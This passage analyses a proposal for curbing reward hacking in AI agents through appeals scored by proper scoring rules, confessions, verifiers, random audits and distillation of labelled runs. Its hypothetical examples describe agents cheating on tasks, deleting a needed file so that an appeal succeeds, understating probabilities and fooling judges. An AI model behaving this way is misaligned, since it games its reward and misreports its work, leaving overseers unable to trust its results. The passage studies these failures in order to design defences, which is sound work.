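A different proposal treats reward hacking as a problem of institutional design. It starts from an argument against patching rewards one exploit at a time. As agents gain tools and take on longer tasks, the number of possible exploits grows far faster than people can close them. Agents also get better at searching for exploits every year, without a matching improvement in the people who write the patches. Even an automatic judge as capable as the agent would need people to tell it which unusual solutions are acceptable, which they can't do for cases nobody has imagined.

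This is a plausible forecast but not a theorem, because it assumes that some exploit always remains. A reward proportional to everything the designer values has no exploits, as Carroll's argument for wages implies, although few designers can measure everything they value. The original argument also applies to the other methods here. A quantilizer needs a trustworthy base distribution and inverse reward design needs a suitable set of possible rewards, so someone still has to supply the missing information in another form.

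The proposal aims to make cheating harder and less attractive than honest work. If a coding task depends on a missing file, for example, cheating may be the only way to pass. The agent could instead appeal by submitting evidence that a judge can check and stating the probability $p$ that the appeal will succeed. Hard cases would go to judges with more computing power and finally to a person. After each task, the agent would also confess any cheating while a separate verifier looked for it, and a higher judge would settle disagreements. Verifiers would keep a record of past exploits, and some runs that looked clean would get a random audit.

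The dominance proof for the appeal rule covers the probability $p$ that the agent gives for its appeal being upheld, but not the decision to appeal. The agent's score for an appeal is a proper scoring rule, such as $-(x-p)^2$, where $x$ is 1 if the judge upholds the appeal and 0 otherwise. Once the agent has appealed, reporting $p$ honestly is therefore dominant, as with forecasts, as long as the agent can't influence the verdict.

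Even adding a constant to the score matters here. If the designer uses $1-(x-p)^2$ and gives 0 for staying silent, the agent can file a hopeless appeal, state a probability of 0 and score 1. With $-(x-p)^2$, the same strategy scores 0, which is no better than staying silent.

The proposal also has a check for agents that stay silent when they should appeal. At random moments the agent must state the probability $p$ that an appeal would succeed, and it loses reward if it states a high probability after choosing not to appeal. This penalty breaks the proof because it gives the agent a reason to understate the probability. For example, if the loss is $0.4p$ and the true probability is 0.8, the agent's expected score is highest at $p=0.6$. The designer can avoid this by making the penalty depend on the judge's verdict instead of the agent's answer, so that an agent that stayed silent about a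 faulty task loses the same amount whatever probability it states.

Making appeals more attractive than cheating is harder. Suppose a task is impossible and a cheat would earn 1 with probability 0.7. A successful appeal must then be worth more than 0.7, including whatever the agent can expect from a replacement task. Now suppose another task is solvable and honest work succeeds half the time. The agent could delete a file that the task needs, appeal with accurate evidence and state a probability of 1. To prevent this, a successful appeal must be worth less than 0.5, so no value meets both conditions.

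If the designer can stop the agent from tampering with the task, she only has to make the appeal worth more than the best cheat. But then she needs to know how much the best cheat would earn, which is hard to find out without a list of the agent's options. Audits have the same problem, because the penalty they need depends on how much a cheat earns. If audits catch 2% of cheats and a successful cheat earns 1, the penalty has to be more than 49 to make cheating worse than earning nothing.

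This approach needs accurate judges whom the agent can't deceive, instead of a list of actions. It also takes computing power and people's time, and it discards training runs that nobody can judge. A verifier that keeps adding stricter tests might teach the agent to write needlessly defensive code.

The proposal's last step is to discard the agent trained on reward and train a new model to imitate its runs, each labelled with how well it went and whether it involved cheating. Users could then ask for an honest run, or for one that earns less than the maximum reward. But if a cheat had fooled every judge, the new model would learn it as an example of honest work.
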